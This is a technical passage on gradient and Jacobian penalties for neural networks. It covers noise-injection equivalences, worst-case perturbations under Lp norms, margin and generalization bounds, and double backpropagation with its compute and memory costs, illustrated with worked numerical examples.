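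The expansion has two further problems. The second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero wherever they exist, so the curvature term vanishes, but the expansion ignores the change in gradient when noise moves an input across a kink. Also, noise that is small in each pixel need not be small overall. On a 784-pixel MNIST image, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel typically has a length of 2.8.

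Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, measured how much the approximation leaves out. They added noise to the inputs and every hidden layer of six-layer networks, so their penalty contains a Jacobian for each of these layers. Across 250 random initializations, with noise variances from 0.1 to 4, the penalty was always larger than the remainder, and it stayed larger through the first 100 training steps. This is only weak evidence that the approximation is good. Stronger evidence is that networks trained with the penalty instead of the noise had similar test losses to those trained with noise throughout training. Rifai and colleagues also found nearly the same test error on MNIST with noise (1.33%) and with a Jacobian penalty (1.31%).

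Even where the equivalence applies, it holds only on average. The effect of a single noisy copy comes mostly from the linear term, which is of order $\sigma$ and cancels only over many copies. The penalty computes the average effect directly but requires a more complicated derivative.

### Noise under cross-entropy

With cross-entropy, the noise penalty is neither the plain logit penalty nor the loss-gradient penalty. For any smooth loss, small noise raises the expected loss by $\sigma^2/2$ times the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each input component. For softmax and cross-entropy this sum is

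$$\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i^2} = \mathrm{tr}\!\left(J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big)J\right) + \sum_c (p_c - \mathbf{y}_c)\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 z_c}{\partial x_i^2},$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Camuto and colleagues keep the trace as their penalty and leave the curvature of the logits to the remainder. The trace is never negative, and it weights the Jacobian by the softmax matrix from the previous section.

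For the earlier two-class example with $J = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$, the trace is 0.45 when the correct class has a probability of 0.9 and 0.05 when it has 0.99. The trace shrinks by a factor of about 9 as the network becomes more confident, compared with 100 for the loss-gradient penalty.

The noise penalty is still closely related to the loss gradient. Suppose the label were random, with the probabilities that the network predicts. If the predicted probability of the first class is 0.9, the squared loss gradient is 0.05 when the first class is correct and 4.05 when the second is. The weighted average is $0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 4.05 = 0.45$, which is the trace. The two are equal in general because the softmax matrix is the covariance matrix of such a random label. The loss-gradient penalty therefore averages to the noise penalty when the labels are as uncertain as the predictions. It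 is much smaller than the noise penalty when the network has learned to fit its training set confidently, with one label per image.

*Invariant backpropagation* (2015) derives an exact equality between noise training and squared gradient regularization for one special case, a single neuron whose predicted probability is a linear function of the input. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, describe the two as equivalent without such conditions, a claim that seems too strong for cross-entropy.

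### The worst perturbation in a ball

Random noise rarely points in the direction that increases the loss most. If the input has $n$ components and the loss gradient is $g = \nabla_x \mathcal{L}$, a random perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ typically changes the loss by about $\varepsilon\|g\|_2/\sqrt{n}$. The change is this small because the components' contributions mostly cancel, whereas an attacker chooses the perturbation so that they add up.

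Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, start from the problem of minimizing the loss under the worst perturbation $\delta$ whose $L_p$ norm is at most $\varepsilon$. This is hard to solve exactly. Even for linear regression, finding the worst $\delta$ means maximizing a convex function. But if one replaces the loss by its first-order expansion, the maximum has a simple form:

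$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \big[\mathcal{L}(x) + g^\top\delta\big] = \mathcal{L}(x) + \varepsilon\,\|g\|_q, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1.$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the *dual* of $\|\cdot\|_p$, which means that $\|g\|_q$ is the largest value $g^\top\delta$ can take when $\|\delta\|_p = 1$. The Euclidean limit ($p = 2$) and the limit per pixel ($p = \infty$) give the $L_2$ and $L_1$ norms from the previous section. In the Euclidean case, the $\delta$ that maximizes $g^\top\delta$ points in the direction of $g$. With a limit per pixel, it changes every pixel by $\varepsilon$, with the same sign as the matching component of $g$. If the limit is on the sum of the absolute changes ($p = 1$), it changes only the component with the largest derivative in absolute value.

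For the gradient $g = (0.3, -0.4)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$:

| Limit on the perturbation | Worst perturbation | Rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ norm at most 0.1 | (0, −0.1) | 0.04 |
| $L_2$ norm at most 0.1 | (0.06, −0.08) | 0.05 |
| $L_\infty$ norm at most 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.07 |

The $L_\infty$ ball is a square that contains the other two shapes, and its corners are at a Euclidean distance of 0.14 from the center, so the attacker with the largest effect also has the largest set of perturbations to choose from.

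Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, used the expansion to relate gradient penalties to adversarial training. Suppose one trains on the average of the loss at $x$ and the loss at the perturbed input. To first order this average is

$$\tfrac12\big(\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L} + \varepsilon\|g\|_q\big) = \mathcal{L} + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\|g\|_q,$$

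that is, the ordinary loss plus a gradient penalty of weight $\varepsilon/2$. They tested this on CIFAR-10 by training the same convolutional network with gradient penalties and with adversarial examples, at many strengths. When they plotted the average gradient norm, the accuracy and the vulnerability to attack against $\varepsilon$, each penalty's curve nearly coincided with that of its adversarial counterpart. Their attacks moved each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, so the result supports the first-order approximation for very small perturbations.

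This argument gives a penalty on the gradient norm, whereas Drucker and Le Cun penalize its square. Finlay and Oberman get the square by removing the limit on perturbation size and defining the attacker's gain as the increase in loss minus $\|\delta\|^2/(2s)$. To first order, a perturbation of size $\rho$ gains at most $\rho\|g\|_q - \rho^2/(2s)$, which is largest at $\rho = s\|g\|_q$, where it equals $\tfrac{s}{2}\|g\|_q^2$. The squared penalty therefore corresponds to larger perturbations for examples with larger gradients. If the loss has curvature of at most $C$, and $s < 1/C$, they show that a penalty weight of $s/(1 - sC)$ instead of $s$ gives an upper bound on the attacker's true gain.

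### Why the L1 norm can grow with the number of pixels

The most common attack model for images limits the change to each pixel, which makes $L_1$ the relevant norm for the gradient. If the gradient's $n$ components have a typical size $a$, its $L_1$ norm is about $na$ and its $L_2$ norm is about $\sqrt{n}\,a$. How these norms change with image size depends on how fast $a$ shrinks as $n$ grows.

In a unit that takes a weighted sum of $n$ pixels, standard initialization draws the weights with variance proportional to $1/n$, so that the sum stays about the same size as $n$ grows. The weights are the unit's derivatives with respect to the pixels, so a typical derivative is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. The $L_2$ norm of the gradient therefore stays constant, but the $L_1$ norm grows like $\sqrt{n}$. Going from 32 by 32 to 256 by 256 pixels multiplies $n$ by 64 and the $L_1$ norm by 8. Simon-Gabriel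 and colleagues prove the same scaling for a broad class of ReLU networks at initialization, almost regardless of architecture. A Euclidean attacker benefits as much when the allowed change per pixel is fixed, because the Euclidean length of the whole change then grows like $\sqrt{n}$.

Training could in principle undo this growth. In experiments on CIFAR-10 images enlarged by copying pixels, the average $L_1$ norm still grew like $\sqrt{n}$ after ordinary training. Stronger adversarial training slowed the growth and eventually removed it.

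The enlarged images contain no new information, so the data don't force the gradient's $L_1$ norm to grow. A network that first averaged the copies of each pixel would divide each derivative among them and leave the norm unchanged. Ordinary training evidently doesn't produce such a network, which is some reason to think that a gradient penalty does more for large images than rescale the logits.

### Where the first-order estimate fails

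The gradient describes the loss at a point, and the loss can rise much faster a short distance away. Finlay and Oberman write $\omega(\varepsilon)$ for the largest error of the first-order expansion over perturbations of size up to $\varepsilon$, so that

$$\mathcal{L}(x + \delta) \le \mathcal{L}(x) + \|\delta\|_p\,\|g\|_q + \omega(\varepsilon).$$

A small gradient guarantees little unless $\omega(\varepsilon)$ is also small. A ReLU network can have a small gradient at an input and still change rapidly very close to it, in which case gradient-based attacks may fail and make the network seem more robust than it is.

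The first-order estimate can be far too low even when the network has no kinks. Suppose the logits in the earlier two-class example are exactly linear in the input, with $J = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$, and the correct class has a probability of 0.99. The loss gradient has a norm of 0.022, so the first-order estimate is that the worst perturbation of length 2 raises the loss by 0.045. The actual rise is 0.62, fourteen times as much, because the loss gradient grows as the perturbation lowers the probability of the correct class.

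This matters for estimating how far an example is from misclassification. *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (Finlay, Calder and colleagues, 2018) proposes dividing the rise in loss needed for misclassification by the norm of the loss gradient. Here the loss would have to rise from 0.01 to $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so the estimated distance is about 31, while the true distance is 2.06. The estimate is too large because confidence has shrunk the cross-entropy gradient. The difference between the logits gives the right distance, since it is 4.6 here and falls by at most 2.24 per unit of distance.

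### From the Jacobian to the margin

For a nonlinear network, the same reasoning gives a lower bound on the margin instead of its exact value. Sokolić and colleagues proved this bound as follows (they use softmax probabilities, but the proof works equally well for logits).

Suppose the network correctly classifies $x$ as $y$, and let $x^*$ be the nearest point where $z_y = z_k$ for some other class $k$. Let $M$ be the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian on the line segment from $x$ to $x^*$. By the same argument that relates the Jacobian to the Lipschitz constant, the logits change by at most $M\|x^* - x\|_2$ along this segment.

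The gap $z_y - z_k$ is the product of the logits with a vector that has $1$ in position $y$, $-1$ in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere. This vector has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the gap changes by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times as much as the logits do. It has to fall to zero on the way to $x^*$. Whichever rival $k$ turns out to be, its gap at $x$ is at least the smallest gap, and therefore

$$\text{margin} = \|x^* - x\|_2 \;\ge\; \frac{\min_{k \ne y}\,(z_y - z_k)}{\sqrt{2}\,M}.$$

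In the linear example, the bound is $4.6/(\sqrt{2} \times 2) \approx 1.6$, while the true margin is 2.06. The bound is lower because the direction that changes the logits fastest differs from the one that closes the gap fastest.

Halving all the logits halves both the Jacobian and the gap, so their ratio and the bound do not change. Finlay and Oberman make this point about defences that flatten a network's outputs, where shrinking the gradients does not help if the gap shrinks by the same factor.

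The $M$ in the bound is the largest norm along the whole path, and the norm at the example cannot replace it. Consider a network with one input and the logits

$$z_1 = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(100x - 1), \qquad z_2 = 0.$$

At $x = 0$ the first class leads by 1 and the Jacobian is exactly zero. The first logit starts to fall at $x = 0.01$, and the classes tie at $x = 0.02$, yet putting zero in place of $M$ would give an infinite margin. Replacing 100 by 100,000 would bring the boundary a thousand times closer, and a penalty measured at $x = 0$ would still be zero.

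Seck and colleagues try to reduce this problem by also penalizing the derivatives at a nearby adversarial example. They argue that if the derivatives are almost zero at both points, the output is almost constant between them. That doesn't strictly follow, since the function could be flat at both points and steep in between, but penalizing the second point makes this less likely.

Computing $M$ along the path to $x^*$ requires knowing where $x^*$ is. A usable version fixes a radius $R$ and takes $M_R$, the largest norm within distance $R$ of $x$. The margin is then at least $R$ or the smallest gap divided by $\sqrt{2}\,M_R$, whichever is smaller. Computing $M_R$ for a large network is still difficult.

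The case for a Jacobian penalty therefore depends on the norm varying slowly enough that its value at an example is typical of nearby inputs. There is some evidence against assuming this. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observed that, during training, the average norm of the loss gradient fell on the training images but rose on the test images.

### A generalization bound from the margin

Wide margins should also help on new data, because a new example close to a training example will then get the same label. Sokolić and colleagues base their generalization bound on this. They assume that every training example has a margin greater than $\gamma$, and they divide the input space into cells less than $\gamma$ across, with a separate copy of the cells for each class. A new example that shares a cell with a training example has the same true class and lies within $\gamma$ of it, so the network classifies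 both correctly. The remaining risk is that new examples fall into cells that the training set covers poorly, and this risk depends on the number of cells.

To count the cells they assume that the inputs lie on a smooth $d$-dimensional surface, which balls of radius $\rho$ can cover using at most $(A/\rho)^d$ of them, for some constant $A$. With $C$ classes and $N$ independent training examples, the following then holds with probability at least $1 - \alpha$:

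$$|\text{expected error} - \text{training error}| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\log 2 \cdot C \cdot 2^{d+1} A^d}{\gamma^d N}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\alpha)}{N}}.$$

Error here means the fraction of examples misclassified. Since a positive margin requires a correct classification, the training error is zero and the bound applies directly to the expected error. When the lower bound on the margin is substituted for $\gamma$, the first term shrinks as the Jacobian's norm near the training examples decreases relative to the logit gaps.

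The bound is very weak as a numerical guarantee. With ten classes, only ten dimensions and $A = 2\gamma$, getting the first term down to 0.1 would require about 1.5 billion training examples. The bound is more useful for explaining which quantities matter, and in particular why a deeper network need not generalize worse.

Sokolić and colleagues looked for this pattern in MNIST networks of two to five layers, trained on 5,000 examples with the rows of each weight matrix normalized. Deeper and wider networks had better test accuracy, although bounds based on the product of the layers' norms predict the opposite. The largest Jacobian norm on the training set fell with depth and width, which fits their explanation, but the largest norm on the test set rose with depth. They use the training-set values to approximate the norm near the training examples, and the test-set values make that approximation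 look doubtful.

The theorem requires a margin for every training example and depends on the largest norm in a neighbourhood, while the penalty reduces the average norm at the examples themselves. A few examples with small margins are enough to make $\gamma$ small, but they hardly affect the average.

Later work tries to close this distance. *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity* (Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo, 2024) derives a bound that scales with a measure of how much the network's function varies, normalized by the margin, and holds for a broad family of data distributions. *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) uses limits on the Jacobian norm to bound the gap between training and test performance, with and without attacks. It also argues that a penalty computed at the training samples remains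 effective beyond them. Under attack, its bound is small only if the perturbations are small too.

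## How double backpropagation works and what it costs

Training with any of these penalties requires differentiating a second time. The penalty already contains a derivative with respect to the input, and gradient descent requires the derivative of that penalty with respect to the weights. Double backpropagation computes this exactly by applying the chain rule to the backward pass as well as the forward pass. Drucker and Le Cun had to derive the formulas by hand, which helped limit their experiments to three-layer networks, as Varga and colleagues note. Software now derives them automatically, and Varga and colleagues implement the loss-gradient penalty in a single TensorFlow statement. The formulas are still useful for understanding how the penalty affects the weights and where the extra computation comes from.

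### A network with two weights

For example, suppose the network $z = w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x)$ has $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 3$, the input is $x = 1$, the target is 5, and the loss is half the squared error. The unit is active, so the output is $sx$ with slope $s = w_1 w_2 = 6$. This gives an output of 6 and a residual of 1. The input gradient of the loss is the residual times the slope, which is 6, and the loss-gradient penalty is its square, 36.

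Changing $s$ affects this penalty in two ways. It changes the slope itself, and it also changes the output and hence the residual. Written out, the penalty is $R = (sx - 5)^2 s^2$, and its derivative is

$$\frac{dR}{ds} = 2(sx-5)^2 s + 2(sx-5)\,s^2 x = 12 + 72 = 84.$$

The slope contributes 12 to the derivative and the residual contributes 72. A penalty on the output's squared slope, $s^2$, also equals 36 here, but its derivative is only $2s = 12$ because it doesn't depend on the residual.

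The derivative of the ordinary loss with respect to $s$ is $(sx-5)x = 1$, and the residual part of the penalty's derivative is this multiplied by $2s^2 = 72$. So the loss-gradient penalty here mostly pushes the model to fit the training example more closely, with extra weight because the slope is steep.

The two parts can also conflict. If the target is 7 instead of 5, the residual is $-1$ and the penalty is still 36. The slope part is still 12, but the residual part is now $-72$, so the derivative is $-60$. A small gradient descent step on the penalty therefore makes the network steeper. This is the regression version of the problem with confident classifiers, and penalizing the slope of the output instead of the loss avoids it.

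### The algorithm for a layered network

Etmann derives the algorithm in a very general setting that covers convolutions and other linear layers. For an ordinary network with $L$ layers it consists of four passes. The forward pass starts from $h_0 = x$ and computes, for each layer $j$ from 1 to $L$,

$$a_j = W_j h_{j-1} + b_j, \qquad h_j = \phi(a_j),$$

where $\phi$ is the activation. The last layer has no activation, so $a_L$ is the vector of logits $z$.

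The backward pass carries a vector $v$, with one entry per logit, down to the input. For the loss-gradient penalty, $v$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits, which is $p - \mathbf{y}$ under cross-entropy and the residual under half the squared error. Write $d_j$ for the result at $a_j$ and $u_j$ for the result at $h_j$. Starting from $d_L = v$,

$$u_{j-1} = W_j^\top d_j, \qquad d_j = \phi'(a_j) \odot u_j \quad (j < L),$$

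where $\odot$ multiplies component by component. The pass ends with $u_0 = J^\top v$, and the penalty is $R = \|u_0\|_2^2$.

The remaining two passes differentiate $R$. Let a bar over a quantity denote the derivative of $R$ with respect to it. Since the backward pass ran from the last layer to the first, differentiating through it runs from the first layer to the last. Etmann calls this the backward-backward pass. It starts from $\bar u_0 = 2u_0$ and computes

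$$\bar d_j = W_j\,\bar u_{j-1}, \qquad \bar u_j = \phi'(a_j)\odot \bar d_j .$$

This is not yet the whole derivative, because the backward pass used numbers from the forward pass. The activation slopes $\phi'(a_j)$ depend on the earlier weights, and so does $v$ if it contains the prediction error. The forward-backward pass accounts for this dependence by going down through the original layers once more:

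$$\bar h_{j-1} = W_j^\top \bar a_j, \qquad \bar a_j = \phi'(a_j)\odot \bar h_j + \phi''(a_j)\odot u_j \odot \bar d_j \quad (j<L).$$

Its starting value $\bar a_L$ depends on how $v$ changes with the logits. If $v$ is fixed, as in a penalty on the gradient of one logit, $\bar a_L$ is zero. It is $\bar d_L$ for half the squared error and $(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)\,\bar d_L$ for cross-entropy, with the same softmax matrix as in the probability penalty.

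The gradients that training needs are then

$$\nabla_{W_j} R = d_j\,\bar u_{j-1}^\top + \bar a_j\,h_{j-1}^\top, \qquad \nabla_{b_j} R = \bar a_j .$$

Each weight matrix appears once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass, so its gradient has two terms. The passes give the following numbers in the small network with the target of 5.

| Pass | Values, in the order computed |
|---|---|
| Forward | $a_1 = 2$, $h_1 = 2$, $a_2 = z = 6$ |
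| Backward | $d_2 = 1$, $u_1 = 3$, $d_1 = 3$, $u_0 = 6$ |
| Backward-backward | $\bar u_0 = 12$, $\bar d_1 = 24$, $\bar u_1 = 24$, $\bar d_2 = 72$ |
| Forward-backward | $\bar a_2 = 72$, $\bar h_1 = 216$, $\bar a_1 = 216$ |

The gradient is $1 \times 24 + 72 \times 2 = 168$ for $w_2$ and $3 \times 12 + 216 \times 1 = 252$ for $w_1$. Each equals the derivative of 84 found above multiplied by the other weight. As in the earlier split, the first term in each sum (24 and 36) comes through the slope, and the second (144 and 216) comes through the residual.

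Etmann, crediting Drucker and Le Cun, describes double backpropagation as ordinary backpropagation through a network of twice the depth, made by joining the forward pass to the backward pass. An automatic differentiation library does much the same when it records the operations of the backward pass and then differentiates them like any other part of the computation.

### What changes with ReLU

ReLU's second derivative is zero away from the kink, so the term with $\phi''$ disappears. This saves little computation for the loss-gradient penalty, because the forward-backward pass still has to carry $\bar a_L$ down through the layers. For a penalty on the logits, $\bar a_L$ is also zero, which leaves the pass with no nonzero input and makes every $\bar a_j$ zero. One can then skip the pass, and the weight gradient reduces to $d_j\,\bar u_{j-1}^\top$.

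The bias gradients $\bar a_j$ are then zero too, so a logit penalty never updates the biases of a ReLU network. This is not true of the loss-gradient penalty, although Varga and colleagues say it of gradient penalties in general. If the small network had biases of zero, the loss-gradient penalty's derivatives with respect to them would be 216 and 72, entirely because the residual depends on the biases.

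Biases affect the penalty even though its derivative with respect to them is zero, because they determine which units are active. If the small network's hidden unit has a bias $b$, then $z = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x + b)$. At $x = 1$, the squared slope is 36 when $b$ is above $-2$ and drops to zero when $b$ is below $-2$, where the unit is off. The penalty's derivative with respect to $b$ is zero on both sides of this jump, so gradient descent has no information that switching the unit off would remove the penalty.

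The slope can also jump when the weights change, because changing a weight can switch a unit on or off. Between jumps, the slope still varies with the weights, which is why training on the penalty works. With the set of active units fixed, the Jacobian is a product of weight matrices with some rows removed, so it is linear in each matrix separately.

Standard arguments for gradient descent assume a continuous loss, so the jumps are a legitimate concern. Etmann argues that averaging the penalty over a batch reduces them. Different examples switch a given unit at different parameter values, so each switch changes the average by only a small fraction of the jump for a single example. Etmann illustrated this by fitting a network with hidden layers of eight and five ReLU units to a sine curve, then varying one weight and one bias. For a single input, the derivative of the penalty with respect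 to the weight jumped. For a batch of 256 inputs, the jumps were still visible, but they were small and close together, and the curves looked almost smooth.

Averaging over a batch makes the penalty look smooth, but the computed gradient still doesn't match the slope of the smooth curve. Suppose a batch of 256 inputs spreads evenly from 0 to 1 in the network $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x+b)$. When the unit switches on or off for one input, the average squared slope changes by only $36/256 \approx 0.14$. At $b = -1$ the unit is active for half the inputs, so the average is 18, and at $b = -1.1$ it is about 16.2. Over changes of this size, the average falls by about 18 per unit decrease in $b$. But backpropagation still returns a derivative of zero, because the derivative is zero for each example separately.

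It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Varga and colleagues saw no optimization problems they could attribute to the jumps, and they suspect that a single weight update rarely changes the set of active units drastically. But Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, found that a strong loss-gradient penalty failed on an ImageNet network with ReLU but not on the same network with smooth activations. A smooth activation has a nonzero $\phi''$, so the computed gradient includes the effect of moving a unit towards on or off.

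### Counting the operations

Multiplying by the weight matrices takes most of the time in a typical network, so Etmann measures cost in linear operations, each a multiplication by some $W_j$ or $W_j^\top$. Plain training needs $L$ of them in the forward pass and $L - 1$ in the backward pass, which can stop before the input. The loss-gradient penalty needs $L$ in each of the forward, backward and backward-backward passes and $L - 1$ in the forward-backward pass, for a total of $4L - 1$. The ordinary loss doesn't need a separate backward pass, because computing the penalty already produces the vectors $d_j$ that plain backpropagation uses.

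This reuse is not possible for other choices of $v$. In that case, Etmann adds another $L-1$ operations for the ordinary loss, which gives $5L-2$. With ReLU and a fixed combination of logits, the forward-backward pass is not needed, and the total is again $4L-1$.

| Objective | Linear operations | With $L = 10$, $C = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | $2L-1$ | 19 |
| Loss and loss-gradient penalty | $4L-1$ | 39 |
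| Loss and penalty with another $v$, in general | $5L-2$ | 48 |
| Exact Jacobian penalty alone, class by class | $L+3CL-C$ | 300 |
| Exact Jacobian penalty alone, optimized | $2L-1+2CL$ | 219 |

The figure of $5L - 2$ is somewhat too high. The forward-backward pass and the ordinary backward pass follow the same recursion through the same layers, so a program that differentiates the weighted sum of loss and penalty can merge them and needs only $4L-1$ operations in every case. These counts leave out the products that form the weight gradients. Including them adds $L$ operations to plain training and $2L$ to training with the loss-gradient penalty, so the penalty still roughly doubles the number of operations.

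The exact Jacobian penalty takes far more computation because it contains one squared gradient per class. All classes share the forward pass ($L$ operations), but each needs its own backward pass ($L$), backward-backward pass ($L$) and forward-backward pass ($L-1$). With $L = C = 10$, the total is 300 operations. Etmann's optimized version, for ReLU networks with a softmax output, reduces this to 219. Without the $\phi''$ term, the forward-backward pass applies the same linear map to every class's starting vector, so one can add up the $C$ vectors and run the pass once. The ordinary loss adds nine operations to either total. For the Jacobian of the logits, even the single shared forward-backward pass is unnecessary, which leaves $L + 2CL$, or 210.

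Automatic differentiation also merges these passes if it computes the gradient of the whole sum over classes at once, but it must then keep all $C$ backward passes in memory. Taking the classes one at a time avoids that but takes the full 300 passes. Etmann's version needs only the lower number of passes and uses constant memory, because it handles one class at a time, adds the result to running totals and deletes everything else.

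The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of classes, however the operations are arranged. With 50 layers and 1,000 classes, the optimized algorithm needs about 100,000 linear operations, while plain training needs 99. According to Varga and colleagues, this is why Sokolić and colleagues penalized each layer separately in their larger networks. Today, practitioners usually estimate the Jacobian's norm from one or a few random projections, each of which takes about as much computation as a single gradient penalty.

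Penalizing the derivative along one known input direction $t$ takes less computation, because it doesn't require the gradient with respect to the whole input. Multiplying $t$ by $W_1$, then by the activation slopes, then by $W_2$, and so on, gives $Jt$ alongside the forward pass. An ordinary backward pass through this longer forward computation then gives the weight gradients. Tangent propagation can use this method. The same idea applies to directions inside a network. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) penalizes how much an unwanted concept, represented as a direction in a hidden layer, affects the output.

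### Measured training time

The loss-gradient penalty should thus take about twice as much computation as plain training. In early measurements on a small convolutional network, Ross and Doshi-Velez found that it slightly more than doubled the time per batch. Adversarial training with a one-step attack took closer to 3 times as long as plain training, because each batch had to go through the network, back to the input to compute the perturbation, and through the network again.

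Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues timed a much larger model, the base-size Swin Transformer, on ImageNet. They used eight V100 GPUs without mixed precision and averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Passes through the network | Seconds per batch | Relative to plain training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 5 | 1.85 | 2.5 |
| Adversarial, three attack steps | 8 | 2.94 | 3.9 |

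The factor of 2.5 is higher than the ratio of about 2 in Etmann's count, probably in part because of attention. Etmann's layers multiply activations by weights, whereas attention also multiplies activations by one another, and the derivatives of such products have more terms. Smooth activation functions also add the $\phi''$ terms, but these take little compute.

Whether adversarial training takes more computation than the penalty depends on the number of attack steps. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass, so $k$ steps and the final update take $2(k+1)$ passes, while the penalty always takes five. Adversarial training with one step therefore takes four passes, one fewer than the penalty, although Ross and Doshi-Velez measured the opposite order with a version of adversarial training that also trained on the unperturbed images. With seven steps, which is common on small images, adversarial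 training takes 16 passes, about three times as many as the penalty.

Besides increasing the time per batch, the penalty may increase the number of batches needed. In Ross and Doshi-Velez's training curves, networks with a larger penalty weight took longer to reach high accuracy on unperturbed images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues had difficulty at the start of training, when the gradient norm changes drastically. They needed an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately, and a warm-up learning rate of about $10^{-5}$. With a non-adaptive optimizer or a higher rate, performance collapsed at the penalty weights required to approach adversarial training, even in networks with smooth activations. Searching for $\lambda$ multiplies the total training time by the number of values tried.

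### Memory, and attention kernels without second derivatives

Plain backpropagation keeps the results of the forward pass in memory until the backward pass has used them. Double backpropagation also has to keep the results of the backward pass, since the weight gradients depend on both $h_{j-1}$ and $d_j$. The memory for intermediate results therefore roughly doubles, while the memory for the weights and the optimizer stays the same. Ross and Doshi-Velez listed the larger computational graph as a disadvantage compared with adversarial training. Adversarial training can discard the results of each backward pass in an attack once it has used them to compute the perturbation.

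They also warned in 2017 that automatic differentiation software did not support second derivatives for every operation. This is now rarely a problem for the standard layers of an image classifier, but it still is for attention, where the fastest implementations are hand-written GPU programs, called kernels, that include only the first derivative.

Attention compares every token (a piece of text or a patch of an image) with every other, so a sequence of $T$ tokens produces a $T \times T$ matrix of attention weights. FlashAttention, the best-known fast attention kernel, computes this matrix block by block in the GPU's small, fast on-chip memory and recomputes the blocks during the backward pass instead of storing the matrix. *FlashBoB* (Givans, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) explains that FlashAttention does not support differentiating through that backward pass. A program that needs second derivatives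 must instead use an implementation that stores large matrices.

Givans and colleagues found that, for one attention layer the size of those in GPT-2 Small and a batch of four sequences, PyTorch's generic differentiation ran out of memory at 8,192 tokens on an 80-gigabyte GPU. At that length, four sequences and twelve attention heads give 48 matrices with 67 million entries each. At four bytes per entry, one set of these matrices takes almost 13 gigabytes, and double backpropagation needs several sets at once.

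Custom code can considerably reduce the time and memory required. *GradMem* (2026) describes a language model method that stores context by taking gradient steps while the model runs, so training requires differentiating through those steps. At 1,024 tokens, a hand-derived second derivative for attention reduced the backward time from about 1,000 to 600 milliseconds and peak memory from about 60 to 30 gigabytes. In the single-layer test by Givans and colleagues, the *GradMem* kernels worked at 8,192 tokens but failed at 16,384.

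Givans and colleagues' own kernel, FlashBoB, extends the block-by-block approach to the second derivative. It goes over the attention matrix twice and stores only two extra numbers per token between passes. The obvious schedule would take four passes, because some sums have to be complete before others can start, but they show that this dependence is simple enough to correct for afterwards. The kernel is exact, and on the same kind of GPU it handled 262,144 tokens. In complete models it was 1.6 to 3.8 times as fast as the fastest exact alternative that fitted in memory, and it allowed sequences two to eight times as long.

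These tests concerned optimizers that use curvature information, not input-gradient penalties, but the operation is the same. The kernel takes the derivatives of a quantity with respect to the outputs of attention's backward pass and returns that quantity's derivatives with respect to all of the pass's inputs. An attention layer contributes this computation to the backward-backward and forward-backward passes. A gradient penalty on a long-context transformer could therefore use the kernel directly, though these experiments did not measure the resources it would need in such training.

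The problem is usually milder for image classifiers. Swin Transformers, for example, compute attention only within small windows of the image, so their attention matrices are small.

### Replacing the second derivative with a finite difference

One can also avoid second derivatives altogether. Finlay and Oberman estimate the gradient norm from how much the loss rises over a short step in the gradient's direction. Let $g = \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x)$ be the input gradient, $\hat g = g/\|g\|_2$ its direction and $\tau$ the length of the step. Then

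$$\|g\|_2^2 \;\approx\; \left(\frac{\mathcal{L}(x + \tau \hat g) - \mathcal{L}(x)}{\tau}\right)^2 .$$

Each training step finds $g$ by ordinary backpropagation, then treats $\hat g$ as a constant, evaluates the loss at $x + \tau\hat g$, and differentiates the right-hand side with respect to the weights. If $g$ is zero, the step sets $\hat g$ to zero as well. Ignoring the dependence of $\hat g$ on the weights is harmless when $\tau$ is small. The loss rises fastest in the direction $\hat g$, so a slight change of direction leaves the rate of increase the same to first order.

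Writing $D$ for the fraction in brackets, the gradient of the penalty becomes

$$2D\;\frac{\nabla_w \mathcal{L}(x+\tau\hat g) - \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(x)}{\tau},$$

where $w$ stands for all the weights. It contains nothing but two ordinary weight gradients, taken at two nearby inputs.

Finlay and Oberman set $\tau = 0.01$. In the two-weight network with the target of 5, the loss rises from 0.5 to 0.5618 over this step. The estimated gradient norm is therefore 6.18 instead of 6, and the penalty, its square, is 38.2 instead of 36. The derivative with respect to $s$ is about 87 instead of 84. With a step of 0.001, the estimated penalty would be 36.2.

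The error in the estimated norm is at most $\omega(\tau)/\tau$, where $\omega(\tau)$ is the largest error of the first-order expansion over perturbations of size up to $\tau$. This bound is also why the direction must have length one. In the example, stepping by $\tau g$ instead would make the step six times as long and give an estimate of 42.5 for the squared norm.

Finlay and Oberman regard this error as partly useful. A small gradient protects an example only if $\omega$ is also small. A penalty that includes the expansion error should help keep $\omega$ small, which an exact gradient penalty does not do directly. In their CIFAR-10 networks, the estimate of $\omega$ for perturbations of length 0.5 fell from 1.80 without the penalty to 0.08 with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.02 with $\lambda = 1$. But those perturbations are fifty times as long as the step in the penalty, and the results include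 no networks trained with exact double backpropagation, so the drop could be an effect of gradient penalties generally.

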